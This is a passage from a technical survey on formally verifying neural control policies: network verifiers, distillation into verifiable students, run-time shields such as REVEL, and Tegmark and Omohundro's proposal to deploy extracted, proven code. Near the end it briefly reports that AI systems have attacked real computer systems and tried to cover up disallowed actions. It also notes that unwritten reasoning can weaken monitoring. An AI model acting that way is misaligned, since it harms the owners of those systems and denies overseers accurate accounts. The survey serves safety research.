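A small, nonzero action error is possible only when some actions are close to each other. In cart-pole, the policy pushes either left or right. If −1 stands for left and 1 for right, the network's error is either 0 or 2, the largest possible. If the teacher's safety guarantee tolerated an error of 2, the system would be safe whatever the network did.

Covering the state space with a grid of test points doesn't work either. Near the boundary where the teacher switches from left to right, two states can be arbitrarily close and still have different actions. The teacher therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and no grid is fine enough to rule out the student and teacher disagreeing somewhere between grid points.

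The nearest equivalent for discrete actions is a permissive teacher that allows both actions near the boundary, with a proof that either is safe. Otherwise, the network has to match the teacher exactly throughout the relevant region, or engineers have to verify the network directly. Direct verification is also the only option when the teacher's proof has no margin. Bastani and colleagues faced this problem with their stable cart-pole tree, because its teacher's stability guarantee did not extend to an approximate copy.

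### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known case of re-verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its designers computed a score for each piece of advice in advance and stored the scores in a table of over two gigabytes, which was large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, to reproduce the scores. A small error in a score can change the advice, so the networks do not necessarily have the table's properties.

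*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks and properties that researchers use to test verifiers. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and 300 ReLU units in six layers. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 cases to verify.

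The Reluplex paper of 2017 introduced these properties. One is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and Reluplex proved this for most of the networks. It also found a counterexample to another property. If the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or output "clear of conflict", but for some inputs it did neither. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

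Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision. They do not guarantee that two aircraft will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how the aircraft move and what the network advises next. A closed-loop analysis covers the whole encounter, including how each decision affects the state in which the next one is made. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran carried out such an analysis in 2022 for networks from an early prototype. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters that end in a collision.

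### What network verifiers can check

Network verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. A growing annual competition tests them on standard problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Each ACAS Xu question had a time limit of 116 seconds.

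The leading verification tools calculate linear upper and lower bounds on every unit's output that hold for a whole region of inputs. When the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases, for example by whether a particular ReLU unit is active, and calculates bounds for each one. Graphics processors can handle many cases in parallel.

The number of parameters says little about what a verifier can prove about a policy. The main track included these problems:

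| Problem | What the verifier has to prove | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | Small changes to some or all pixels don't change the answer | 138 million | 150,528 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | The output stays within a range around a linear formula | 203,000 | 4 |
| ACAS Xu | Single pieces of advice are reasonable | 13,000 | 5 |
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | The system never leaves a safe set | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
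| Drone controller | The drone is stable in a given region | 275 | 6 |

The VGG16 problems concern small changes around individual images. The last two rows cover closed-loop properties that must hold throughout a region of the state space, and their networks are tiny. For these, the designers merged the controller, a model of the system and the certificate into one network that represents a single step of the loop. If the verifier proves that no step leads out of the safe set, the set is an inductive invariant and the proof covers runs of any length. The drone's physics is modeled by a small network trained to approximate the real equations, so the stability proof applies to that approximation.

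The taxiing problem is a version of the error-margin condition. A list of linear formulas, each with a permitted range around it, approximates the network. If the verifier confirms that the network stays within every range, a safety proof that allows for those ranges also covers the network. The verifier checks all states in a region at once, so it needs no grid of samples. The competition's new file format also allows several networks in one property, so a property can limit how far a student differs from a neural teacher.

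Verifiers still can't answer some questions about networks trained to be easy to verify. In one set of problems from six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unanswered with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, including 14% of those about one network.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although α,β-CROWN did so only once. Vibecheck, which came second, settled 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Because of rounding, an input very close to a decision boundary can be a counterexample on one computer but not on another. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

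### Students trained to be easy to verify

Two networks can compute exactly the same function but differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a tool that supplied problems for the 2026 competition, rewrites a network into an equivalent one for which the same property is harder to prove. Verification-friendly distillation instead trains a student that is easier to verify than its teacher but only approximately equivalent to it, so the final proof applies to the student.

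Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, describe R4V, a tool that simplifies a network for verification by deleting or shrinking layers and then training the smaller network to match the original. They tested it on DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images. Each of the ten properties they checked requires the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the correct one if no pixel changes by more than 2.

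| Network | Units | Mean squared difference from the original | Average time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82,669 | 0 | 20,000 seconds, with no answer |
| Student with a few layers removed | 74,045 | 0.008 | 5,000 seconds |
| Student with most layers removed | 161 | 0.062 | 30 seconds |

Removing about a tenth of the units cut the time to a quarter of what it had been. Reluplex can't handle the original's image-processing layers, so Shriver and colleagues trained another student that kept only the last five layers. Reluplex proved all ten properties of this student in under a minute each. But the student is a poor copy of the original. Its mean squared difference from the original is 0.062, the same as the 161-unit student's. A network that always steered straight ahead would pass any test in which the correct angle was close to zero, so proofs of this kind are useful only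 if the student drives well.

The results were less favourable for DroNet, a network of more than 475,000 units that steers a drone and predicts collisions. One verifier could not process the original network. On a simplified student, it settled all 20 properties in about ten minutes each, but reported 12 as false. It is unclear whether the original violated the same properties, since nobody could check it. A different verifier settled only three of the 20 within 24 hours, even after R4V had reduced the student's input to images of 10 × 10 pixels.

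Another approach keeps the structure but makes the student's output change more gradually. *Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts with several imperfect controllers and uses reinforcement learning to decide how to mix them in each state. It then distils the mixture into a single network. During distillation, it sometimes shifts the input in the direction that most increases the student's error, and it penalises large weights. Both measures lower the student's Lipschitz constant.

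For a simulated oscillator, the constant was 7.6 for the new student and 20.5 for a student trained by plain imitation. Computing an invariant set, from which the system provably never leaves the safe region, took about 32 minutes for the new student and 11 hours for the plainly trained one. For a second system with three state variables, the verifier proved the new student safe for 15 steps from a small box of starting states. The verifier ran out of memory and crashed after 12 steps on the plainly trained student.

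The verifier in these experiments replaces the network with a polynomial, calculates how far the two can differ, and treats the difference as a disturbance. A network with a small Lipschitz constant needs a simpler polynomial or fewer pieces, which explains much of the time saved.

A smaller constant also helps with inheritance. If the two constants in the covering formula add up to 4 instead of 8, samples can be twice as far apart, and a four-dimensional grid needs only a sixteenth as many points. But training the student can't reduce the teacher's constant, which is part of that sum. A student much flatter than its teacher also can't follow it closely where the teacher's actions change quickly.

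Wang and colleagues proved safety only for part of the state space. They estimated overall safety by simulating each system from 500 random starts, and their students stayed safe in 98.6% to 99% of these runs. On cart-pole, the student that was easier to verify stayed safe in 98.6% of runs, compared with 99% for the plainly trained one.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) deals with a similar conflict between performance and verifiability in image classifiers. Adversarial training, a common way to make a classifier robust, trains the network on images that an attack has altered to fool it. The resulting networks resist most attacks, but verifiers can rarely prove that they are robust. Certified training instead includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective, which makes robustness much easier to prove but the networks less accurate.

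De Palma combines the two methods. The student learns to reproduce the values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained teacher, while certified training keeps the student easy to verify. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, where each colour value may change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 88.2% | 81.6% |
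| Correct under a strong set of attacks | 73.3% | 70.7% |
| Proved correct for every permitted change | 1.2% | 64.4% |

The figures in the last row come from the first 500 test images, with up to ten minutes of computation for each. The teacher withstood the attacks on 73.3% of images, but the verifier could confirm its robustness on only 1.2%. The student is almost as robust in tests, and the verifier proved that robustness for most images.

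Most of the improvement in provability comes from certified training rather than from the teacher. Over six runs, students trained in the same way averaged 63.5% proven accuracy without a teacher and 64.4% with one. The teacher raised accuracy on unaltered images more, from 79.8% to 81.6%. With larger permitted changes, up to 8 on the same scale, the teacher improved accuracy on unaltered images by about one point and made no clear difference to proven accuracy.

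## Neural policies guarded by a verified program

An unverified network can be guarded by checking each action it proposes before the system carries it out. If the check can't show that the action is safe, a verified program, called the shield, acts instead. The guarantee applies to the composite policy formed by the network, the check and the shield. Unlike error margins and network verifiers, this approach doesn't require evidence about the network itself.

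### The composite policy and its proof

Let f be the network and g the shield. The shield comes with an inductive invariant φ, a set that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves while g is in control. Let N(s, a) be the set of all states that action a could lead to from state s, according to a worst-case model of the environment. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, define the composite policy as

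h(s) = f(s) if N(s, f(s)) lies entirely inside φ, and h(s) = g(s) otherwise.

We can prove by induction that h is safe. Every run starts in φ. Suppose the state at step t is in φ. If the network acts, the check has confirmed that every possible next state is in φ. If the shield acts, the next state is in φ because the system never leaves φ under g. Either way, the state at step t + 1 is in φ, so the run stays in φ and never reaches an unsafe state. The proof uses no property of f, so it holds even if the network is untrained or picks its actions at random.

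In the corridor with a pit at cell 9, the invariant can be {0, …, 8} and the shield can be the program that always walks left. If the network always steps right, the agent goes from cell 0 to cell 8 in eight steps. Another step right would leave the invariant, so the shield steps left to cell 7. The network then steps right again, and the agent alternates between cells 7 and 8 forever. It never falls into the pit, even though the network and the shield disagree in every cell. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this kind of oscillation at the edge of the safe region can make a real system unstable.

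The composite keeps the shield's safety guarantee but may lose its other properties. In this example, the always-left program reaches cell 0 from every start, but the composite never settles there. Guarantees about stability, expected return or reaching a goal would need separate proofs.

The check in effect turns the shield into a permissive program that allows any action certain to keep the system inside φ. Nobody has to prove in advance that the network takes only allowed actions, because the check enforces this at every step.

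### What the proof depends on

The worst-case model has to include everything the real environment can do. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, and a step right sometimes carries the agent two cells. The check blocks a step right from cell 7 if the model includes this slip. Otherwise it approves the step, and the agent can slide into the pit. The check also depends on the current state, so the model has to allow for sensor errors.

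The invariant determines how much freedom the network has. If every episode started in cells 0 to 7, {0, …, 7} would also be a valid invariant, but it would stop the network one cell earlier than necessary. The smaller set is not valid here because episodes may also start in cell 8.

The check must run before every action and finish in time. It usually predicts the state only at the end of each time step, so the proof doesn't cover what happens in between. The prediction may also be approximate. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) uses Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant throughout each step. The paper notes that this can be inaccurate for highly nonlinear systems.

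### Shields computed before training

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield before the agent starts learning. The user writes the safety property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and supplies a simplified finite model of the environment. An algorithm then solves a game in which the environment picks any observation the model allows and the controller responds with an action. The solution is the set of all states from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. This set is the largest invariant in that model, and the shield allows every action that is certain to keep the system inside it.

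One example is a 100-litre water tank with a valve that must keep each setting for at least three seconds. When the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second, and there may be no outflow. The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. Checking only one second ahead wouldn't be enough, because the valve couldn't be closed again in time to prevent an overflow.

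Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action could make a later violation unavoidable in some environment consistent with the model. A coarser model is consistent with more environments, so the shield blocks more actions.

Shields were tested in two grid worlds, a driving task, a water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The shields for the first four tasks each took two seconds or less to compute. Shielded agents never violated the specified properties and usually learned faster than unshielded ones. In the driving task, an unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. The Seaquest shield covered only two rules about when the submarine should surface, so it offered no protection against enemies.

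Engineers can also add a shield to a finished network, but this may reduce performance more than training with the shield does. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) explains that a network trained without the shield may have learned an unsafe strategy that conflicts with the shield, which makes each override more disruptive.

A network trained with a shield still needs it after training. If the shield replaces an unsafe action and the network still receives the reward, the network can learn to propose unsafe actions because they have no bad consequences. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing such proposals, but point out that the final policy may still make some.

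### Programs synthesised to guard a network

Zhu and colleagues work with continuous states and actions. They extract a program from a trained network, prove the program safe, and use it as the network's shield. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a simple form for the program, such as a weighted sum of the state variables. Tune the weights to bring its actions close to the network's in the states the program visits, with a large penalty for unsafe states.
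2. Search for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, at most zero in every starting state, and never increases during a step under the program. The states with E ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant.
3. If the search fails, try again with a smaller set of starting states.
4. Repeat the process for any starting states not yet covered, and join the resulting programs with if–then branches.

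The joined program is safe because each branch keeps the system inside that branch's own invariant. For one nonlinear oscillator, the method needed two linear formulas, neither of which was safe from every starting state by itself. The method might never finish, since the sets of starting states can keep shrinking, but it succeeded on all 15 benchmarks. The program is made to resemble the network so that the shield interrupts less often, and the safety proof does not depend on that resemblance.

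Zhu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps each on every benchmark. The networks alone violated the safety property on eight of the 15 benchmarks, and the guarded networks never did. The table shows five of those eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Failures of the network alone | Shield interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle, guarded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
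|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with a filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The guarded network settled faster than the program on all 15 benchmarks, so the network is worth keeping. Guarding the network added 2% to 21% to the running time. Even on the oscillator, the shield acted in fewer than 2% of the five million steps, and 74% of these interventions prevented a decision that was actually unsafe. In the platoon, the network often proposed another unsafe action right after an override, so the shield had to act several times in a row. All the tests ran in simulation, so they provide little evidence about how well the models match real machines.

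A more flexible invariant allows more actions but takes longer to evaluate. In a separate test on the self-driving car, raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 cut interventions by only 4%, while the extra running time rose from 7% to 27%.

If the safety requirement changes, engineers can replace the shield and keep the network. Zhu and colleagues tightened the limit for a pendulum network from the 90 degrees used in training to 30. Without a shield, the network entered the unsafe region 41 times in 1,000 runs. A new shield program with its own proof prevented every violation and overrode 414 of five million decisions.

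### PROPEL: alternating between programs and networks

Zhu and colleagues extract the program once, after training. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, instead move back and forth between the two forms during training. Their method, PROPEL, narrows the representation gap because each round starts again from a program. A round has three steps:

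1. **Lift.** Add a network to the program, so that the action becomes π(s) + λ·f(s), where π is the program, f is the network and λ is a small constant.
2. **Update.** Keep the program fixed and train the network by reinforcement learning to improve the combined policy.
3. **Project.** Use DAgger to synthesise a new program that imitates the combined policy.

The network starts with random weights, so lifting changes the program's actions slightly. If the network's output started at zero, every property of the program would carry over. The update should improve the return, but a safety proof for the program would still hold only if the network's contribution stayed within the program's error margin, which PROPEL neither calculates nor enforces. The projected program only approximates the combined policy, so it may lose some of the improvement, and any safety property needs a new proof.

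PROPEL doesn't carry a safety proof through this loop. Verma and colleagues did verify a smoothness property of a finished program in 0.49 seconds.

The PROPEL experiments used five tracks in the racing simulator TORCS, with 25 training runs per track. The baselines included networks trained with DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, and students extracted from those networks by NDPS and VIPER. On the track where the networks were fastest, the median lap took 79 seconds for the networks, 108 for NDPS programs and 94 for PROPEL programs. PROPEL can also produce trees, whose median lap took 78 seconds, compared with 84 for VIPER's trees.

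On the two hardest tracks, the networks and their NDPS and VIPER students crashed in 68% and 92% of training runs, respectively. PROPEL's programs crashed in 16% of runs on each track. Part of this advantage came from PROPEL's starting point, a slow, hand-written controller that never crashed. When PROPEL started from DDPG networks instead, it also failed on several tracks.

### REVEL: keeping every intermediate policy safe

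Anderson and colleagues adapted this loop so that every policy the agent uses during training is provably safe. Their method, REVEL, starts with a hand-built shield g and an invariant φ that proves g safe. It replaces PROPEL's sum with the composite policy h.

| Step | What changes | Effect on performance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | A network learns to imitate the shield | Roughly unchanged | Preserved, because g and φ stay the same |
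| Update | Gradient steps alter the network | Should improve | Preserved, because g and φ stay the same |
| Project | A new shield g′ imitates the composite | May get worse | Proved again, with a new invariant φ′ |

No step requires verifying the network. Otherwise, the loop would need a proof about the network in every round, and Anderson and colleagues report that the best verifiers of the time couldn't verify any of their networks within half an hour.

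Projection is the difficult step because the new shield must be both close to the composite and provably safe. REVEL's shields divide the state space into regions and use a linear formula in each. To improve a shield, the algorithm splits a region in two and fits a new formula in each half. Before each adjustment to a formula's coefficients, it finds a box of values around the current ones and uses abstract interpretation to prove that every formula in the box is safe. If the adjustment would move the coefficients outside the box, the algorithm uses the nearest point inside. It then computes an invariant for the complete shield.

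The new invariant may leave out states that the old one contained. Changing shields mid-run could therefore leave the system in a state that the new proof doesn't cover, so a new shield should take over only at the start of a run.

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control tasks, including adaptive cruise control and steering around obstacles. They compared it with DDPG, with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which optimizes a policy subject to a limit on safety violations, and with a version of REVEL that never updated its shield.

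| Compared with | REVEL's performance | Violations by the other method during training |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Competitive or better on 7 of 10 tasks | On 8 tasks |
| CPO | Better on 4, slightly worse on 2 | On 8 tasks |
| Fixed shield | Better on 4, by a wide margin on 2 | None, by construction |

CPO, which was designed for safe learning, averaged 9,906 violations per training run on the pendulum. In the cruise-control task, the cars trained with DDPG and CPO hit the car in front. The car with the fixed shield braked earliest, and REVEL's car closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing.

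Updating the shield took most of the computing time, an average of 87% on eight of the tasks. On one of them, the updates took about seven hours, while training the network took 16 minutes. The guarantee depends on worst-case models that Anderson and colleagues built by hand, with straight-line upper and lower bounds around functions such as the sine. The safety properties they checked cover a limited time, and the model of the environment stays fixed throughout training.

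### The regret bound

REVEL also has a theorem about performance. Regret here is the amount by which the average cost of the shields g₁, …, g_T from T rounds exceeds the cost of the best possible shield g*. With J for expected cost,

E[(1/T) · Σ J(gₜ)] − J(g*) = O(σ·√(1/T + ε) + β + L·ζ).

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, ε is the largest projection error, β is the bias from sampling, ζ is an upper limit on the probability that the shield acts, and L is an upper limit on how quickly the gradient of the cost can change. PROPEL has the same bound without the last term. That term appears because, when the shield acts, the outcome doesn't depend on the network's proposal, so the network learns nothing from that outcome.

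More rounds of training shrink only the 1/T term. The projection error appears under a square root, so reducing it by a factor of 100 reduces its contribution by only a factor of 10.

The theorem requires the cost to be a convex function of the policy, which means that a policy that averages the actions of two others never has a higher cost than the average of their costs. Obstacle avoidance violates this condition. One good policy may pass the obstacle on the left and another on the right, but the average of their actions heads straight for it. One of REVEL's tasks has this layout, with an unsafe box between the start and the goal and a route around either side.

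Other conditions are also hard to meet. REVEL searches for new shields heuristically, so nothing guarantees a small ε. If the network keeps proposing unsafe actions, the shield may act often, which makes ζ large. Two of the conditions contradict each other if taken literally. The policies must form a vector space, where any policy can be scaled up without limit, yet the distance between any two policies must be bounded. The theorem presumably applies to a bounded part of that space.

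The bound is therefore a rough guide to what affects learning, but it doesn't predict how well a real network will do. It also applies to the shields, whereas REVEL's final product is the composite. The safety proof doesn't depend on any of these conditions.

### Distilling the composite into one network

A composite is more complicated to run than a single network because it needs a model, an invariant and a backup program at every step. Engineers may want to distil it into one network, but this removes the run-time check. The safety proof then no longer applies, because it relied on the check to block unsafe actions.

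A student trained on the corridor composite whose network always steps right might copy it in cells 0 to 7 but miss the one correction in cell 8. Starting from cell 0, this student falls into the pit on the ninth step. With discrete actions, the student's probability of failing in the model is still at most T·e, because the composite never fails there.

With continuous actions, the composite is hard to distill into a ReLU network for two reasons. Its action can jump where control passes from the network to the shield, and the student can't reproduce that jump exactly because its output changes continuously with its input. The check also approves actions that only just keep the system inside the invariant, so a tiny imitation error in those states can take the system out. A designer could create a margin for such errors by making the check stricter, but the shield would then intervene more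 often.

In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) measured the effect on a simulated race car. Their teacher was a model predictive controller with a safety filter, which replaces a proposed action with the closest one it can certify. The filter certifies an action if the car could take it, then brake and steer towards the centre line, without leaving the track during the next 15 predicted steps.

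| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Average lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 | 5.171 s |
| Expert with the filter | 0 of 120 | 5.219 s |
| Network that imitates the expert | 55 of 360 | 5.144 s |
| Network that imitates the filtered expert | 24 of 360 | 5.189 s |
| Network from interleaved training | 7 of 720 | 5.139 s |

None of the networks had a filter when tested. Those that imitated the filtered expert committed fewer than half as many violations as those that imitated the unfiltered one, but they still committed some. Cao and Borrelli conclude that "safe labels alone do not give a safe policy".

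The paper's own method, interleaved training, alternates one step of ordinary imitation with up to eight steps that pull the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. Adding a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss led to violations in 5.8% of episodes at its best setting, compared with 1.0% for interleaved training.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the states the network visits while it collects training data. Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain imitation on data from an interleaved run, and these had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 for networks trained the same way on data from a plain run.

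Cao and Borrelli's theorem about interleaved training shows that the network's actions become safe on the training states, under conditions that the racing task doesn't meet. It doesn't cover other states. Four of the six final networks had no violations in 120 episodes each, but at 95% confidence each could still have a failure rate of up to 2.5%. They still recommend a run-time filter as a fallback.

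In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a network with a safety filter in simulation, then ran it on a real humanoid robot without the filter. During training, the filter corrected unsafe actions, and the reward encouraged the network to avoid needing correction. The filter used a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe region and which some available action can always keep from falling too quickly towards zero. The real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. Yang and colleagues prove a result about filtered motion in discrete time steps, but their evidence for the unfiltered network is experimental.

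*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a shield that can either guide training and then be discarded or stay on as a run-time monitor. The paper recommends keeping it on particularly when the learned policy has no safety guarantee of its own.

### Learned and probabilistic shields

Many robots have no exact model from which to compute an invariant, so recent work often learns the guard as well. The composite has the same structure, but its proof no longer applies unless someone verifies the learned guard.

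*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) distils a barrier function, which uses information available only in training, into a filter that needs only the robot's camera images. It evaluates the filter by success and collision rates over 100 simulated trials for each combination of policy, filter and scene. Distilling a guard thus raises the same problem as distilling a guarded policy, because the evidence changes from a proof to a set of trials.

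In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a learned filter guards a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets. The same filter worked with a weak and a strong policy, so engineers could improve the policy without retraining it. With the strong policy, the robot still spilled one sweet, which a sound proof would have ruled out.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains a robot's task policy together with a learned filter and fallback policy, and keeps all three at deployment. According to the paper, using the same filter in training and deployment is critical because the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. A different filter at deployment might interrupt those tactics.

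A shield also can't check an action reliably if imperfect perception gives it the wrong state. The conformal shield therefore takes a set of states that the agent might be in and returns a set of allowed actions. The number of possible state sets grows exponentially with the number of classes the perception system can predict, so the paper suggests computing the shield during operation, only for the sets that occur.

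Other recent shields permit a small risk instead of none. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes a shield before training and masks actions that exceed a chosen safety threshold. In one grid world with lava, the choice between thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 affected how far the agent had to stay from the lava.

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't keep the risk of the whole run below the same limit. If every step of a 200-step run has an independent 0.1% chance of an accident, the run has an 18% chance of one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) therefore defines a shield as a function that turns one whole policy into another. The shield's decisions can depend on the history of the run as well as the current state, so it may allow different actions on two visits to the same state.

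## The proposal to deploy extracted code instead of the network

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose removing the network from deployment, whereas a shield still lets it act whenever its proposed action passes a check. A network would learn a task, and an AI tool would extract what it had learned as ordinary code. That code would replace the network once it came with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want this to work for systems far more capable than the controllers discussed so far, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

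### Learning in a network, running as code

Tegmark and Omohundro write that the "black box helps for learning, not for execution." Networks are easier to train than programs, but this advantage is gone once training ends. The network is then just one way to organise a computation across many processors, and they think conventional software can be equally efficient.

They divide the work into four steps:

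1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires.
2. Write the specification that the code must meet.
3. Generate code that meets it.
4. Generate a proof that the code meets it.

Networks already do the first step better than people for tasks such as translation. People would still control the specification, with AI helping them find gaps in it, and AI would write the code and the proof. The result would be proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which software comes with a proof that a machine can check. Hardware would run only code that has a valid proof, and riskier systems would have to meet stricter specifications.

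A language model could write the code directly, much as a physicist can write down how objects fall. Alternatively, a second AI could inspect the network's weights and internal activity and convert what it finds into code. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need to reach AGI before it can write down everything it knows as code, which could be too late for safety.

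The proposal relies on re-verifying the code after extraction, so the proof does not require any property to carry over from the network. A poor extraction makes the code less useful but does not invalidate the proof. However, extraction can lose any good behaviour that the specification leaves out. For example, a driving network may have learned to slow down near schools, while the specification only forbids collisions in an environment model that contains no children. The extracted code could fail to slow down near schools and still pass verification.

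*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a broader programme that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. The paper mentions replacing networks with verifiable software as one complementary approach, but the programme doesn't depend on extraction, because a guarantee counts even if the AI remains a network that nobody understands. Doubts about extraction therefore leave most of the programme intact, though both proposals are open to doubts about specifications and world models.

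The full extraction proposal has four premises:

1. The useful behaviour has a program small enough to check.
2. Automated methods can find that program at the scale of current models.
3. People can specify the property they want and build a sound model of the world.
4. Someone, or some AI, can find the proof.

### A program small enough to check

Translating a network exactly always yields a program, but that program can be as hard to check as the network. The proposal to deploy extracted code requires a program with a simpler structure.

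Results on small networks give the proposal some support. MIPS turned recurrent networks into short Python programs, and the D-RASP method reduced a four-layer transformer to three lines. Tegmark and Omohundro also point to findings that language models reuse similar circuits and can sometimes be split into modules. A tool can verify each module of a program separately, so even a long program can be checkable. People have done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, although it took enormous effort.

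However, the networks that researchers have decompiled mostly perform tasks with known short algorithms, such as sorting and counting. A short formula describes how objects fall, but nobody can write down a comparable rule for recognising a face. For some tasks, even the shortest accurate program may have to contain a huge number of learned details. In simple rule languages, the number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

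A large program may still be easy to check if the property doesn't depend on most of it. Suppose a program looks up a drug dose in a table of a billion learned entries, then lowers any dose above a fixed maximum to that maximum. A verification tool only has to examine the last step to prove that the dose never exceeds the maximum. Proving that every dose suits the patient would require examining the whole table, and would also require a model of the patient. The premise is therefore plausible for limits that a small part of the program can enforce, but much less plausible for claims about how good the program's outputs are.

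Tegmark and Omohundro expect that replacing the network with extracted code will not reduce performance, but this holds only if the code fully reproduces what the network does. Their evidence that code can do better comes from basic tasks such as interpolation in a few dimensions, where networks are less precise than traditional methods. In contrast, the NDPS racing programs had slower lap times than the networks they were distilled from.

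### Finding the program automatically

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro were optimistic about interpretability. Researchers can see every weight and every unit's activity in a network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, and the field was advancing quickly with few people. They expected AI to take over interpretability work. To measure progress, they proposed a set of test problems. Each would use a known algorithm, such as Quicksort, to generate training data for a network, and a tool would then have to recover that algorithm, or an equivalent one, from the trained network.

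Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from fully reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that the DeepMind team would instead work directly on practical safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team's main goal used to be breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to help AI safety within 18 months. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has been more tractable.

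Code that replaces a network has to produce an output for every input, including inputs the network handles with mechanisms nobody has explained, so a partial account of the network is not enough to extract such code. A text description of what the network is representing can alert a monitor to a problem, but nobody can run it in place of the network.

The change in priorities counts against the rapid progress that Tegmark and Omohundro predicted, because the researchers with the best access to large models are no longer making full understanding their main goal. The published successes are also on a much smaller scale. But the change does not show that full extraction is impossible. Several of Lindsey's reasons for it are about urgency, since AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need tools that work now.

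Having a language model write the code directly makes interpretability unnecessary. Language models have become much better programmers since 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro described them as useful assistants that still made mistakes. But a model can write a good program for a task without putting its own skill into that program. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, their explanations may become a poorer guide to how they work.

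### Specifying the property and modelling the world

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, for example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add DNA synthesis machines that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. They acknowledge that it is much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world.

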